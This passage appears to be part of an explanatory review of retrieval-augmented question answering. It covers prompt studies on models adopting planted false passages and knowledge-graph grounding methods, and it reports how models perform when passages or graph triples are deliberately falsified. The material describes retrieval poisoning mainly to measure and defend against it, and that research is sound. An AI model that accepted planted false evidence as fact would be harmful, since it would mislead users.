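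### Separating the check from the priority rule

The Verify prompt changes two things at once, so Lai and Huang added two more prompts. "Passage-first" gives the passage priority without requiring a check. "Soft" instructs the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seems wrong. They compared all four prompts on the 902 most recent questions, using only the false passages. The table shows how often three of the five models adopted the false answer.

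| Prompt | Priority | Check | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Memory | No | 90.7% | 93.6% | 82.3% |
| Passage-first | Passage | No | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Verify | Passage | Yes | 79.2% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Soft | Memory | Weighs both | 92.0% | 92.7% | 69.0% |

Switching from Baseline to Passage-first raised adoption in all five models, and switching from Passage-first to Verify lowered it in all five. For o4-mini, adoption rose 15.1 points and then fell only 1.8, so it was higher under Verify than under Baseline. For Llama, it rose 6.0 points and then fell 17.5, so it was lower under Verify than under Baseline.

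This is good evidence that a priority rule can do harm by itself, but weaker evidence that checking helps, because the prompts also differ in when they allow the model to abstain. If the passage is insufficient, Passage-first tells the model to use its own knowledge if it can, while Verify tells it to abstain. Some of the apparent benefit of checking could come from the instruction to abstain. Lai and Huang also didn't run the four-way comparison on the earlier events, where Verify did the most harm.

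Results differed between the earlier and later events mainly because the models knew so little about the later ones. Without a passage, they answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of those questions correctly, so Verify had few correct answers to displace. Most models already adopted the false answer about 90% of the time under Baseline, which left little room for an increase. On the full set of later events, Verify lowered adoption in three models, hardly changed it in two, and raised it only in o4-mini, by 13.7 points. Where adoption fell, the models mostly abstained instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adopting the false answer to 247 questions, but it abstained on 243 of them and answered only four correctly. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

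The results for the earlier events fit this explanation. Verify made GPT-5.1 adopt false answers 37.3 points more often on questions it had answered correctly without a passage, and 13.9 points more often on the rest. For o4-mini, the increases were 60.4 and 41.1 points, so giving up answers it knew explains only part of its problem.

### Putting the model's knowledge first

Lai and Huang also tested an "Adversarial-Aware" prompt, in which they warned the model that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told it to trust its own knowledge if the two conflicted. On the earlier events, this prompt restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced. GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of 552, and o4-mini recovered 611 of 707.

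That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had already answered all of those questions correctly under Baseline, which also favors their own knowledge. Comparing the new prompt with Baseline is more informative. Combining the published rates for known and unknown questions shows that GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer about 22% of the time, down from 42.7%, and o4-mini about 25%, down from 33.9%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point in every model. So the explicit warning seems to help, at least for events that the models could have learned about in training.

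The remedy should do worse when a model's knowledge is out of date. If a model still remembers the kuna as Croatia's currency, the prompt describes a true passage about the euro as "likely wrong". A model that follows the prompt will answer "the kuna", and it will make this mistake more reliably when its memory is stronger.

FutureBench doesn't measure this case separately. On the 902 most recent questions, the knowledge-first prompt lowered o4-mini's false-answer adoption from 82.3% to 75.2% and its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. The accuracy loss is small, but the model had no correct answer in memory for most of these questions, and the study groups outdated answers with abstentions and other errors. When a model has no answer of its own, the prompt tells it to use the passage cautiously, so the rule that would cause trouble in the Croatian case may rarely have applied. A direct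 test would use facts that changed after training, keep only the questions on which the model confidently gives the old answer, then supply the new answer in a true passage.

A rule to always trust the passage improves accuracy only if the passage is right more often than the model's memory when the two conflict. Suppose that in 1,000 questions, the model's memory is right and the passage false 20 times, while its memory is outdated and the passage true 50 times. On those 70 questions, a model that always trusts the passage gets 50 right, compared with 20 for a model that always trusts its memory. If false passages have been planted and the questions are about well-known, stable facts, trusting memory could easily be more accurate.

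## How a knowledge graph supplies facts, and what a correct one adds

A retrieved passage and a model's memory can both be wrong, so a developer might add a knowledge graph as a third source. If a passage gives the franc as France's currency and the graph gives the euro, the disagreement at least shows that the answer needs checking. How much this helps depends on how the system connects the model to the graph and whether the graph's facts came from a source other than the passage.

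### Triples pasted into the prompt

To help a model answer "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?", software in the simplest design matches "Paris" to the right node in the graph and collects the triples around it, such as (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, euro). It adds them to the prompt, and the model reads them as text and answers in its own words. The model can misread a triple, ignore it, or answer from memory and cite a triple afterwards. The software can also fail before the model answers, because if it only collects facts one step away from Paris, it leaves out the euro.

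Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, measured how much the choice of triples matters. He gave models 50 Wikidata triples for each of 125 questions and scored their answers by F1, from 0 to 1. When he kept the answer path but replaced every other triple with unrelated facts, the score across four models barely changed (0.579 before, 0.583 after). When he swapped in the whole subgraph of a different question, which removed the answer path, the score across all six models fell from 0.627 to 0.231, even though the prompt also let them use their own knowledge. So a retriever of this kind should above all avoid missing the path, and some irrelevant triples seem to do little harm.

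A graph such as Wikidata can serve as a check on the passage about the franc, because its volunteers didn't get their entry about the euro from that passage. But the design doesn't guarantee that the graph is independent of the passage, since the same software would paste in triples from any graph, including one built from the passage itself.

### A query that a database runs

In the second design, the model translates the question into a formal query, and a database runs it. In simplified form, a query for the currency question looks like this:

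find ?currency where (Paris, capital of, ?country) and (?country, currency, ?currency)

The database returns exactly what the graph contains, in this case "euro". A model then usually turns the result into a sentence, and it can still add something from memory when it does.

The bigger risk is that the query fails. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, point out that model-written queries often can't run and so produce no answer. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested GPT-4.1 in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, none of its queries returned anything at first, because it invented names for the entities. After they added a search for the real names and examples showing the direction of the relations, 82% of the queries returned a result.

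A query can run without error and still return the wrong answer. If the model writes "official language" instead of "currency", for example, the query returns "French". As with pasted triples, the graph is independent of the documents only if its builders used other sources.

### Answers restricted to paths in the graph

Other methods make the model find a route through the graph. In Reasoning on Graphs, a trained model first writes a plan that contains only relations, here "capital of" followed by "currency". Software follows the plan from Paris and finds the path Paris → France → euro. The model then reads the retrieved paths and writes an answer. Because the plan names no countries or currencies, it keeps working when facts change. For example, once the graph records that Croatia has adopted the euro, the same plan returns the euro for Zagreb.

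*Think-on-Graph* (2023) has the model choose the route one step at a time. Software lists the relations attached to Paris, the model keeps the few most promising, and the process repeats with the entities they lead to. After each round, the model also judges whether it has enough facts to answer (*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, 2025). The model might discard "capital of" too early, or stop at France and supply the currency from memory.

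The strictest version comes from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*. Software collects the paths that start at Paris, up to a chosen length, and stores them in a prefix tree, which shows how each path can continue. A small trained model then writes a path token by token, and the software multiplies the probability of each token by a constraint:

C = 1 if some stored path begins with the text so far, and 0 otherwise

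If the graph contains only the euro edge, the model can't write a path from France to the franc. The paper calls this "zero hallucination", but its definition requires only that the path exist in the graph. The model then writes a candidate answer without this constraint, and a larger general model reads several paths and candidates and writes the final answer, also without it. If the graph wrongly contained only the franc edge, the constraint would rule out the path to the euro.

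A path can also exist and still not support the conclusion. Both path papers give an example in which Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie, and both infer that Charlie is Alice's child. But Charlie could be Bob's son from an earlier marriage. The training may encourage such mistakes, since both methods learn from the shortest paths between the question's entities and the correct answer, whether or not those paths justify the answer.

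Both papers tested their methods on Freebase, a large general graph that existed before the questions. Like Wikidata, it could therefore contradict a false passage, but this ability doesn't come from the path restriction.

### A graph extracted from the documents

The fourth design builds the graph from the documents. Microsoft GraphRAG splits them into chunks and uses a language model to extract the entities and relations from each chunk. It groups closely related entities into communities, has a model summarize each community, and combines those summaries into broader ones. To answer a question, the model reads summaries at the level of detail that suits the question. This helps with broad questions about a large collection, where no single passage contains the answer. LightRAG also uses a language model to extract a graph from documents.

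If one of the documents is the false passage about France, the extraction step produces (France, currency, French franc). The model could then cite a "graph fact" that is just the passage without its author's style or any warning signs. The extracting model can also introduce errors, for example by merging Paris, Texas, with Paris, France. Such a graph isn't independent of its documents, but it can still help reveal a conflict when two of them disagree, because the two edges from France appear side by side. Methods such as TruthfulRAG use this.

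### Why a graph might protect an answer

A graph might offer protection partly because people can check its facts before anyone relies on them. That protects the currency answer only if somebody has checked the edge from France to the euro and keeps it up to date. Probably nobody has done this in a graph that a model extracts from web pages.

A graph can also record where each fact came from. One version of the system that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested labels every fact it extracts from a document, so a person can trace the fact to its source. But the label doesn't make the fact true, and a prompt that contains only the triples omits the label. Recording a fact's origin protects an answer only if software or a person uses that record to reject weak sources.

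Explicit relations should reduce misreadings, since (Paris, capital of, France) leaves less room for interpretation than a paragraph about French history. This depends on the model understanding the name of the relation. Canedo gave his six models the same triples in seven formats. The five formats with readable names scored between 0.580 and 0.589. The other two used Wikidata's codes, such as P166 for "award received", and scored 0.503 and 0.495. The design can't fully separate the names from the syntax, but the names are the likelier cause, since one of the five was also by far the longest and most technical. (His "prose" format is also just triples written in a row, so the experiment doesn't compare a graph with ordinary text.)

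Finally, a database lookup returns exactly what the graph contains, including any planted falsehoods. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested a hand-written lookup that used no language model, and it answered 100% of their questions about facts in the graph. However, they had written it in advance for that type of question, and a user who asks something unexpected needs a model to write the query.

### The clinical study

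Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested whether a graph of correct facts raises accuracy. They used PrimeKG, a public medical graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Four models answered 150 to 200 questions without the graph, with triples pasted into the prompt, and with the results of database queries. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries for all four models, so differences in how well they write queries didn't affect the comparison.

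They then invented drugs, diseases and symptoms, put them in a second graph, and wrote 150 four-option questions about them. No model could have learned these facts in training.

| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, graph queries | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, graph queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
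| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

On MedQA, neither method changed any model's score by more than 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error. On the invented facts, the models went from guessing to nearly perfect scores, a gain of 75 to 79 points. A third test put both kinds of fact in one graph. The models already answered every question about 24 textbook treatments correctly, so the graph didn't help there, but it raised their scores on 80 invented facts by 68 to 78 points.

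In the experiments so far, only one arm had the new facts, so the gains could have come from the information or from the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru separated the two by writing 40 new facts into ordinary text and asking 80 questions about them. With no source, the model got 20% right. With the relevant passage in the prompt, it got 100%, as did a system that extracted the same facts into a graph and looked them up there. The new information raised accuracy, and putting it in a graph didn't raise it further. The graph did reduce the number of model calls. The system needed 40 to extract the facts and none for the remaining 40 questions, while the text version needed one for each of the 80.

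This control is small, and the paper doesn't name the model used. Both versions had perfect scores, so the test could not show an advantage for either. The researchers gave the model the right passage, so a real text search might do worse. They also work for the company that makes the graph database they tested, although their main finding doesn't make the product look good.

They attribute the MedQA result to the models already knowing the facts in PrimeKG, but that can't be the full explanation. GPT-4.1 nano got more than a quarter of the questions wrong without the graph, and adding the graph barely reduced that number. Either the model knew the facts and reasoned badly, or the queries didn't retrieve the facts needed to answer.

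Questions about new facts can also be easy to answer. The researchers asked about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. Without the graph, the models picked the right drug about 84% of the time, apparently because drug names follow a system. A name ending in "-penem", for instance, indicates an antibiotic. The models consistently failed on only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no clue to the rare blood cancer it treats.

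None of these experiments included a false passage or a false triple, so the study shows when correct facts help but not whether they protect a model from incorrect ones.

### When public facts do help

Canedo's results suggest that a graph can help even with facts in a model's training data. His questions came from Wikidata, which the models had almost certainly been trained on. On the 82 questions that needed one or two facts, the models scored 0.231 from memory and 0.710 with the graph. A model can fail to recall a fact it was trained on, especially an obscure one, so public graphs can probably fill many such gaps.

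On the other 43 questions, which needed at least three facts, the models scored higher from memory (0.427) than with the graph (0.270). Canedo first took this as a sign that graph facts interfere with longer reasoning, then retracted the finding. He had told the models with the graph to use only the supplied facts, but had let the others use whatever they knew. Only 16 of the 43 subgraphs contained the answer. When he told both groups to use only the supplied facts, the graph helped on questions that needed one, two or three facts, but had no clear effect on those that needed four.

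But that baseline is artificial too, because a model told to use only the supplied facts can hardly answer anything when it gets none. It scored 0.035 on average, compared with 0.299 when it could use its memory. The measured benefit of a graph therefore depends heavily on whether the model without one is allowed to answer from memory.

### The same articles as text and as triples

*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) compared text with triples on a larger scale. A language model extracted a graph from 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles on Latin American culture, each paired with one multiple-choice question. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, answered 60.2% of the questions correctly without context, 75.6% with the best-matching triples in the prompt, and 93.4% with the best-matching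 passages.

G-Retriever, a system that also feeds the model a numerical summary of the subgraph, reached 89.7%. It needed 875 tokens of text in the prompt, compared with 2,814 for the passages. However, it was trained on other questions from the same set, while the methods using passages or pasted triples had no comparable training.

The text and the graph came from the same articles, but the graph held less information because extraction drops whatever the model doesn't turn into a triple. Poulenard and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between G-Retriever and the passages to this loss. G-Retriever's score rose to 91.4% when they gave the extracting model hints drawn from the test questions, which supports their explanation. The loss explains less of the poor result for pasted triples. G-Retriever scored 14 points higher with the same graph, so the graph probably contained many needed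 facts that the software failed to select or the model failed to use.

### Open-ended answers

Most of these tests have short answers. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces OKGQA, a test made of requests that need a paragraph-long answer, such as a comparison of the leadership styles of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. For each request, software searched DBpedia, a public graph derived from Wikipedia, for facts within two steps of the entities named in the request, and cut them to about 150 triples. It then selected separate triples, paths or one connected subgraph for the prompt.

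The main measure, FActScore, splits a reply into single claims and gives the share that Wikipedia supports.

| Context | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5% | 65.7% |
| Separate triples | 72.5% | 67.7% |
| Paths | 75.6% | 70.5% |
| Connected subgraph | 75.3% | 70.1% |

Three smaller open models improved similarly, from 41–45% without context to 63–65% with subgraphs. Scores were also higher with the graph on a second measure, which checks the claims with Google searches, but the difference was smaller. GPT-4o rose from 82.5% to 90.8% with subgraphs.

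Passages alone gave GPT-4o 71% of the improvement it got from subgraphs, and GPT-4o-mini 78%. The rest may not come from the graph form, because the two setups gave the models different information. The graph setup started from facts about entities the benchmark had already identified, while the text setup had to search Wikipedia. The text setup also asked the model to reason step by step, which slightly lowered GPT-4o's score when the researchers tried it without documents.

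The scoring may also favor the graph. A reply that restates a few DBpedia facts will score well when checked against Wikipedia, and FActScore does not penalize omissions.

Sui and colleagues also corrupted varying shares of the graph's edges by deleting them, attaching them to the wrong entities, or swapping or replacing their relations. Corruption reduced accuracy least when the model received connected subgraphs. When it received separate triples or paths, its answers became less accurate than step-by-step reasoning without a graph once about half the edges were corrupt. The harshest corruption replaced relations with similar but wrong ones, and the graph stopped helping once around 40% of edges were affected. The researchers report these results only in charts and a short description.

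They conclude that a graph can reduce false claims even when part of it is wrong, and add that Wikidata is unlikely to be half wrong. This is reassuring about scattered mistakes, but the test used randomly chosen edges and long replies. A long reply contains many claims, so one wrong edge can spoil only a few of them. A single wrong edge does far more damage when the question has one short answer that depends on it, as the GRACE results showed.

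### A graph built from misleading documents

In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026), Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues tested the fourth design on irrelevant or false documents. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini five retrieved documents per question, either as text or as a graph that Microsoft GraphRAG had built from them. In the prompts they show, the graph replaces the documents. They also tried several prompts with the graph. The table shows accuracy when the documents contained false answers.

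| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Documents as text | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Graph, nearly the same prompt | 1.0% | 11.1% |
| Graph, GraphRAG's own prompt | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Graph, prompt to use only the supplied facts | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Graph, prompt to use the model's knowledge too | 24.2% | 35.4% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because their prompts are nearly the same. Turning the documents into a graph lowered accuracy for both models, and GPT-4o-mini lost 60 points. The extraction may have removed clues in the text that something was wrong. GPT-3.5 did better with the graph than with the text only when it was also prompted to use its own knowledge. No arm of the experiment combined that prompt with the text, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prompt.

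The graph looked better on questions that require combining several documents. With nearly the same prompt and no irrelevant documents, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 55.0% with the text version to 83.8% with the graph. When 40% of the documents were irrelevant, it rose from 34% to 71%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.8% with no irrelevant documents and from 80% to 73% with 40% irrelevant, although other prompts raised it above the text version. GPT-4o-mini built the graph for both models, so GPT-3.5 was using information extracted by a stronger model, which could explain much of its gain.

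Amamou and colleagues also measured how often the models reported factual errors in the false documents. With the prompt that allowed the model's own knowledge, GPT-4o-mini reported errors in 100% of cases, up from 77% with the text. They say it then corrected 86% of them, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 35.4%. They don't report how often the model claimed to find errors in true documents with the same prompt, so the 100% could partly reflect a tendency to report errors in any document.

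## When the graph is incomplete, wrong or at odds with the text

A system that searches both documents and a knowledge graph may get a different answer from each. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such conflicts. In each conflict in its test set, ConflictQA, the text passages support one answer and the graph's triples support another, and one of the two is wrong. On simple questions, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer 87.28% of the time when the sources agreed, 51.88% when the text was wrong, and 32.05% when the triples were wrong.

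### Triples against text

Zhao and colleagues started from two existing sets of questions that a knowledge graph can answer. Software collected paths from the entity in each question to the answer, and three people kept only the paths they all accepted. The text came from the opening of the Wikipedia article about the answer, and GPT-4o added any needed fact that the opening left out.

To create a conflict, the researchers had GPT-4o suggest a plausible wrong answer and put it into the triples in place of the right one. GPT-4o also wrote Wikipedia-style passages from the false triples. The prompt warned the model that the evidence might conflict. The researchers ran every case with the evidence in two orders and averaged the results.

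The 802 single-step questions each need only one fact, which either source can supply. The table shows exact match for half of the models.

| Model | Sources agree | Wrong triples | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.28% | 7.61% | 52.44% |
| GPT-4o | 85.41% | 32.67% | 46.57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.28% | 32.05% | 51.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.41% | 30.30% | 53.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 79.30% | 33.23% | 40.15% |
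| o3-mini | 86.91% | 38.03% | 52.56% |

All 12 models scored lower with wrong triples than with wrong text. But they didn't simply believe the triples in every case they got wrong, because exact match gives no credit to a reply that contains both answers. Such a reply gets 2/3 in F1, which here compares the list of answers given with the list of right answers. GPT-5.1's F1 with wrong triples was 46.74%. If every partly correct reply contained one right and one wrong answer, the share of such replies was

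(46.74 − 32.05) / (2/3) ≈ 22%

That leaves about 46% of replies that were simply wrong. With wrong text, the same calculation gives 25% of replies with both answers and 23% that were simply wrong. These estimates are rough because some questions have several right answers, but wrong triples seem to have caused about twice as many outright errors as wrong text.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models prefer short, explicit triples when they answer directly. That seems plausible, since a triple states the answer in a few words, while the passages ran to more than 300 tokens per question. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence's form. GPT-4o wrote the false passages to express the false triples, whereas the true passages were general encyclopedia introductions with at most a small addition. If the true passages stated the answer less directly, models would have been more likely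 to choose a wrong triple over a true passage, even if they had no preference for triples.

The order of the evidence also mattered for some models. When the triples were wrong, Qwen3-8B's F1 was almost 20 points higher if the correct source came first. For o3-mini, the difference was less than one point.

Asking the models to reason step by step moved their answers toward the text. When the triples were wrong, this raised exact match for 11 of the 12 models. The exception was o3-mini, which already reasons before it answers. When the text was wrong, Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B made more errors, while GPT-5.1 and the reasoning models improved.

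One question asks in which city the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. The triple correctly says that Richard Nixon died in New York City, but a false passage about Los Angeles says he died there. GPT-4o gave both cities when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it chose Los Angeles and explained that the text was more detailed. The passage was longer, but that isn't evidence about where Nixon died.

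### Questions that need both sources

Another 430 questions require the model to combine text with triples over several steps. One asks where the film that won the 2018 Golden Lion was shot, and only the triples identify the film. In the wrong-triples condition, the text contains the correct answer, and the researchers add false triples. In the wrong-text condition, the triples contain the correct answer, and the researchers add a false passage. The table shows exact match before and after these additions.

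| Model | False triples added | False text added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.35% → 33.72% | 80.00% → 44.42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.14% → 33.72% | 82.79% → 55.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.79% → 26.74% | 74.19% → 51.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 54.88% → 36.98% | 81.86% → 39.30% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 43.49% → 34.88% | 76.51% → 44.42% |
| o3-mini | 48.14% → 37.67% | 74.65% → 48.60% |

False text did more damage than false triples to the three reasoning models, the reverse of the usual pattern. DeepSeek with reasoning lost a third of its score when the triples were wrong and more than half when the text was wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on text while they work through a problem, which would fit the effect of step-by-step prompts.

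Their results make that explanation less certain. Five of the nine ordinary models, including GPT-4o, also lost a larger share of their exact-match score to false text than to wrong triples. Scores in the two conditions were already very different before the false evidence was added, apparently because the models found the answer more easily when it was in the triples. After it was added, 11 of the 12 models still scored lower in the wrong-triples condition.

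### Listing the candidates before choosing

Zhao and colleagues also propose a two-stage method, XoT, to make models less dependent on the form of the evidence. In the first stage, the model lists every answer that the evidence could support and writes a short explanation for each, without judging which is right. The prompt tells it not to mention whether an explanation comes from text or triples. In the second stage, the model compares the explanations and picks an answer. For the Nixon question, GPT-4o listed both cities and then chose New York. (Its explanations did mention the triple and the text, despite the instruction.)

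The table shows exact match on single-step questions, first with the ordinary prompt and then with XoT. The last column averages the two conditions.

| Model | Wrong triples | Wrong text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.67% → 43.14% | 46.57% → 41.90% | 39.6% → 42.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.41% → 39.78% | 43.77% → 40.40% | 40.1% → 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 33.23% → 36.53% | 40.15% → 36.53% | 36.7% → 36.5% |
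| o3-mini | 38.03% → 39.78% | 52.56% → 38.78% | 45.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.61% → 13.34% | 52.44% → 21.57% | 30.0% → 17.5% |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 13.47% → 9.35% | 47.07% → 18.45% | 30.3% → 13.9% |

With XoT, the four stronger models scored almost the same whichever source was wrong, so the method largely removed their preference for triples. But only GPT-4o became more accurate on average. Even when each candidate answer has an explanation, the model still has to choose between them, and XoT gives it no new information for doing so. The two small models did much worse, perhaps because they kept more of the candidates they had listed.

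The results on multi-step questions are better. GPT-4o's score rose from 33.72% to 42.79% with wrong triples and from 44.42% to 46.51% with wrong text, and GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek also gained in both conditions. The published XoT results cover only questions with a conflict, so they don't show whether listing alternatives makes a model less accurate when its sources agree.

### Methods that have to follow the graph

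In ConflictQA, a correct passage could contradict a wrong triple, but methods that answer from paths in the graph often have no such passage. *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro's 2026 master's thesis, tests, on graphs with false answers, three of the path methods described in the previous section.

He took 1,462 questions, whose subgraphs averaged about 3,900 edges, and changed the answer everywhere it appeared in the subgraph. Following ClashEval, he made slight, significant and comical changes. For example, he moved years by 3, 30 or 100 and had a language model invent altered names. In a fourth version, he replaced most answers with meaningless eight-character strings so the model answering the questions could not recognize them. GPT-4.1 nano then read the retrieved paths and answered.

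| Answer in the graph | Graph-constrained Reasoning: graph's answer | Graph-constrained Reasoning: true answer | Reasoning on Graphs: graph's answer | Reasoning on Graphs: true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87% | same | 80% | same |
| Slight change | 64% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant change | 52% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
| Comical change | 63% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| Meaningless string | 24% | 21% | 7% | 35% |

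Without a graph, the model answered 58% of the questions correctly. A correct graph raised this share considerably, but a wrong one lowered it by even more. With slight changes to the graph, the share fell to 10% under Graph-constrained Reasoning, 48 points lower than without a graph.

Dell’Oro ranks Graph-constrained Reasoning above Reasoning on Graphs because its answers agreed with the graph more often. But Reasoning on Graphs was better at resisting a false graph, giving about twice as many true answers for the first three kinds of change.

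The path restriction also does little to control the final answer. Graph-constrained Reasoning never produced a path that wasn't in the graph, but the model reading those paths often gave a different answer. When the nano model failed to give an altered graph's answer, a suitable path was available in 75% to 86% of cases. The failure therefore usually occurred in the last step, where neither method restricts the model.

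Changing the names in the graph also affected the search for paths, but in only one of the methods. Graph-constrained Reasoning found at least one suitable path for 95% of the original questions and 85% when meaningless strings replaced the names. The model that writes its paths seems more likely to produce familiar names. For Reasoning on Graphs, the share stayed at 87% because its plans contain only relations.

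The third method, Think-on-Graph, produced no path for 77% of the questions with GPT-4.1 nano and 50% with the full GPT-4.1. Dell'Oro didn't establish why, so the cause may be the software or setup rather than the method. He tested the full GPT-4.1 on only 86 questions, too few to compare it reliably with the nano version.

Errors in the question set probably also affect the results. Dell’Oro read 100 closed-book answers that had been scored as wrong and found that 44 were valid. For instance, the model answered that Jamaicans speak Patois (Jamaican Creole), but the reference answer was "Jamaican Creole English Language". The model's closed-book accuracy was therefore higher than 58%, which would make the damage from the false graphs larger than measured.

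### Lost facts and suppressed knowledge

A graph search can also return a subgraph that is true but belongs to a different question. In the test described in the previous section, Canedo's models scored 0.627 with the right subgraph and 0.231 with an unrelated one. The unrelated facts may have confused them, but they had also lost the correct facts. Their score of 0.299 with no graph helps to separate the two effects:

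total fall = 0.627 − 0.231 = 0.396

loss of correct facts = 0.627 − 0.299 = 0.328

remaining difference = 0.299 − 0.231 = 0.068

By this calculation, about 83% of the fall came from losing useful information. At most a small part would have come from unrelated facts suppressing what the models already knew.

Even the 0.068 isn't a reliable measure of suppression, because the prompts also differed. The models with a subgraph had a permissive prompt, which told them to combine the supplied information with their own knowledge, while those without one were told to answer to the best of their knowledge. This difference in wording could explain the whole 0.068, or it could hide a somewhat larger effect. Canedo says he would need to run the permissive prompt without a subgraph to find out.

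Scores also varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored higher with an unrelated subgraph (0.387) than with none (0.334), as did GPT-5 Mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with an unrelated subgraph. The models that did well were evidently answering from memory. With an unrelated subgraph, the average score was 0.551 on questions the models could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions they could not. The second figure is more realistic for a company's private data, which no model has learned.

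When Canedo kept the answer path, adding unrelated triples did no measurable harm, even on 48 questions that the models could not answer alone. The models cited slightly more irrelevant evidence, and the share of cited triples that matched the supplied ones fell from 91.4% to 88.8%. But he tested only complete paths and fully unrelated subgraphs, so his results don't show what happens when a search finds only part of the path.

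Some of his subgraphs were faulty by accident. The one for a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and the politician Alex Salmond, because the software had picked the wrong Alexander. The model received true facts that could not answer the question, with no indication that they were irrelevant.

### The instruction to use only the supplied facts

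Missing facts lower scores much more when the prompt is strict. When Canedo told the models to use only the supplied facts, they scored 0.005 with an unrelated subgraph, compared with 0.035 with no facts, or 0.019 with no facts and a reworded instruction. The scores are near zero mostly because the models declined to answer, so they are not evidence that the models believed false information.

In the comparison that Canedo retracted, only the models with a graph had the strict prompt. The graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions that need three facts and by 0.338 on those that need four. When both groups had the strict prompt, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 and 0.147, respectively. The gain on four-fact questions isn't statistically reliable, because it comes from only 12 questions.

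Despite the retraction, a graph may still sometimes make a model's answers worse. When Canedo let the models in both groups use their own knowledge, they scored 0.425 with the graph and 0.545 without it on the four-fact questions. This is weak evidence of harm, because the two groups again had slightly different prompts and only four of the 12 subgraphs contained the answer.

He could not measure how much the strict instruction hurts performance when the graph is correct. The strict prompt required a fixed format that the scoring software could read, while the permissive one let models answer freely. Depending on how the software handled the free answers, the strict prompt lowered F1 by 0.045 or raised it by 0.039, and both differences were statistically significant.

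### Relevant facts that don't complete an answer

Losing a whole subgraph is an extreme case. More often, a graph will contain most of the facts needed and lack one of them. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested this with a five-state version of the four-state test by Pham and Tran. It has 4,028 questions, each with five versions of its subgraph, or 20,140 pairs of question and graph. For the question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, the versions are:

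| State | Change to the subgraph | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Euro |
| Severed | Removes an edge on the answer path | Insufficient information |
| Similar distractors | Adds entities like the answer, such as the franc as a former currency | Euro |
| Hub distractors | Adds entities with many connections, such as Europe and the EU | Euro |
| Swapped | Replaces the euro with the franc | French franc |

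In all five states, the model chooses from the same four options: the true answer, the swapped answer, "Insufficient information to answer", and one other wrong answer.

The scoring has the same limitation as FaithEval's. In the swapped state, a model gets credit for saying that France uses the franc, so a high score shows faithfulness to the graph, not resistance to errors. In the severed state, a model that answers "the euro" from memory gets no credit. The average over the five states therefore measures whether a model follows its evidence, and may not reliably predict how often a user would get a true answer.

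Pham and colleagues trained a small network to score each triple's relevance to the question. Software adds these scores as notes beside the unchanged subgraph, and the main model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, receives both. The notes raised accuracy in all four states in which the graph supports an answer, but lowered it from 55.41% to 47.39% on severed graphs.

The currency example shows how that can happen. If the edge from France to the euro is missing, (Paris, capital of, France) is still relevant, and the notes will mark it as important. This clearly marked evidence probably makes an answer seem justified to the model, even though a necessary fact is missing. The notes scored each triple but didn't show whether the triples together completed the path.

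To fix this, the researchers added a check in which the network estimates the probability that the subgraph's triples together support an answer. If the probability falls below a threshold, the system skips the main model and replies that the information is insufficient. They trained the network on pairs of intact and severed subgraphs and used 300 separate questions to choose the threshold.

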